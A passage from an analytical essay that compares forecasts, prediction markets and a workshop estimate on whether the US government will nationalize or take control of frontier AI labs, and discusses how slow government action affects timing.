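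His predictions about technology did much better in the same assessment. Models that reason at length appeared within months of his essays, and a graduate-level science test that he expected models to master within a generation or two was close to saturation by May 2026. Political events often contradicted his predictions. He expected officials who understood AGI to tighten export controls, but the Trump administration scrapped a rule restricting AI chip exports in May 2025 and later allowed Nvidia to sell more powerful chips to China in return for a share of the revenue. Private money has also reduced the need for Congress to pay. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a $500 billion data center plan, without waiting for a government project.

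*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* attributes the difference to what he was forecasting, since computing power and spending follow fairly steady trends, whereas elections and coalitions do not. The timing objection would also predict that technology arrives on schedule while politics lags. But Tabarrok would expect much the same, so the record so far can't show whether the government is slow or uninterested.

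Aschenbrenner could still be right that a state project will start but wrong that it will succeed. If the medium warning ends in late 2029 and a state project takes 24 months, officials have to start by late 2027. A project that began in late 2028 would fit his prediction but finish about a year too late. The short warning ends around August 2027, so a 24-month project would finish too late even if it began today.

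### What forecasters and traders expect

The most careful forecast of government control came from the institute's workshop, where six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy spent three hours on the question. They assumed that by the end of 2035 someone in the United States would be the first to build AI that speeds up research on algorithms tenfold, and they estimated the chance that a government-led project would build and acquire it. This counted only if the government decided when training started and stopped, and received the finished model to use as it saw fit.

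Experts and forecasters gave an average estimate of 34%, with a 90% interval of 11% to 61%. The experts averaged 40% and the forecasters 28%. Most of the 34% came from two cooperative arrangements, a consortium of labs under government leadership (14%) and a single private contractor (9%). A government lab accounted for another 4% and legal compulsion for 3%. Nationalization, in which a private lab starts the work and a government lab finishes it, accounted for only 4%.

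The participants had already considered the timing objection. Four of the 11 gave it as a reason for a lower estimate, because AI might reach the threshold before a slow government enacted a plan. Three thought the government was more likely to acquire the system after a company had built it, which would not count. Lowering the 34% average further to account for timing would therefore be a mistake. The discussion changed few minds, so the average mostly reflects what the participants believed when they arrived.

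Forecasters on the site Metaculus are more skeptical. Metaculus's 2021 question on whether the first AGI will come from a government project stood at 10% in October 2024 and 11% in July 2026, when the forecast for a for-profit corporation was 87%. A similar Metaculus question, which asks about "a nationalized organization" instead, stood at 12% in December 2024. Nationalization is only one way to create a government project, so its probability should not be higher, and differences of a point or two between such questions mean little.

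Traders on Kalshi, a real-money prediction market, give much higher odds on a looser question. Their contract pays out if, by the start of 2030, Washington has gained "operational control of any private AI company or project". Seizing a minor startup would count. The suspension of one of Anthropic's products probably would not, because the company continued to run everything else. PredictMarketCap (2026) recorded a 37% chance on March 18, and Octagon AI later recorded 40%. But traders had exchanged only 419 contracts, and in April the price fell nine points and recovered two days later for no known reason.

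Manifold, where people bet play money, shows how much depends on the definition:

- Manifold's *"Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029?* requires at least 200 researchers at a secure location, a project "primarily in the domain of national security" and a trillion-dollar outlay on computing. It stood at 35% in January 2025.
- Manifold's *America Nationalizes Major AI org before 2029* requires only that the federal government "assumes ownership or control" of a major lab. It stood at 23% in September 2025, even though its condition looks much easier to meet.
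- Manifold's *[Carlini questions] US or China has created a public AI "Manhattan Project"* accepts a single government investment of $10 billion in either country. In April 2026 it stood at 42% by 2027 and 77% by 2030.
- Manifold's *Will the US government functionally seize control of Anthropic by EOY2027?* counts the "power to override the board of directors and executive leadership" on core decisions, including the deployment of models. It stood at 14% in April 2026, two months before the government overrode Anthropic on exactly that.

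The last two markets had only seven and four traders. Aschenbrenner's essays raised the probability in another market, Manifold's *Will the US government take control of OpenAI or its major technologies*, by 15 points, though no official had done anything. Most of these prices also predate the June shutdown.

The questions behind Kalshi's 40% and Metaculus's 11% differ in too many ways for the gap to show that most takeovers would come after AGI. No question on these platforms covers whether the government would gain control before a lab had decisive capability, which is what the timing objection is about. The closest is probably *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?* (Anthony, 2020), which shows an estimated start date of November 22, 2027, as of October 2025. If such a project took 24 months to build, it would be ready in November 2029, just as the medium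 warning ran out.

### Takeover before AGI, after AGI, or partial control throughout

People who forecast nationalization may mean any of three things, and the timing problem affects each differently.

Aschenbrenner predicted a government takeover before AGI, and the workshop and Metaculus tried to estimate its probability. Slow government lowers the odds of this kind of nationalization most, because officials have to want control before they have seen the finished system. The 12% that the model gives for a timely state project is a little too high for a takeover before AGI. The model's deadline is decisive capability, so it also counts projects that the government completes after a lab reaches AGI but before the lab can resist.

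After AGI, the evidence would be much clearer and officials would be more likely to want control. In the model, the government wants a state project 30% of the time and gets it in time 12% of the time, which leaves 18% in which it tries too late. The fifth premise determines how many of these late attempts succeed. If a lab with decisive capability could always resist, they would all fail, and the total chance of nationalization would stay at 12%. If Herd is right that armed agents could still walk in, nearly all would succeed, and the total would be close to 30%. If half succeeded, it would be 21%. Timing may therefore affect the date of nationalization much more than its likelihood.

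Current events best support a forecast of partial government control throughout, since the government has already blocked releases and obtained promises of early access. The Cairo Review predicts that the labs will become something like defense contractors, with private owners, security clearances and government priority in a crisis. It lists four developments that could push Washington further: a model that crosses a widely recognized danger threshold, a major training run that officials learn about too late, military dependence on the labs, and a shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. Slow institutions only modestly hinder this kind of control, because officials can add one measure at a time. But if a late discovery prompts them to act, much of the warning time may already be gone.

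"Nationalization" can refer to partial control. The criteria in Manifold's *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* include federal licenses for large training runs and government ownership of more than 25% of voting shares. A forecaster could win a bet on such terms while the lab's executives still decided what to do with AGI.

Partial control can still raise the odds of a full takeover. If government supervisors were already inside a lab when officials decided on a state project, the supervisors would know the lab's staff, its computers and how far its research had progressed. That knowledge could save enough time to matter, even if the government was no more eager for a state project than before.
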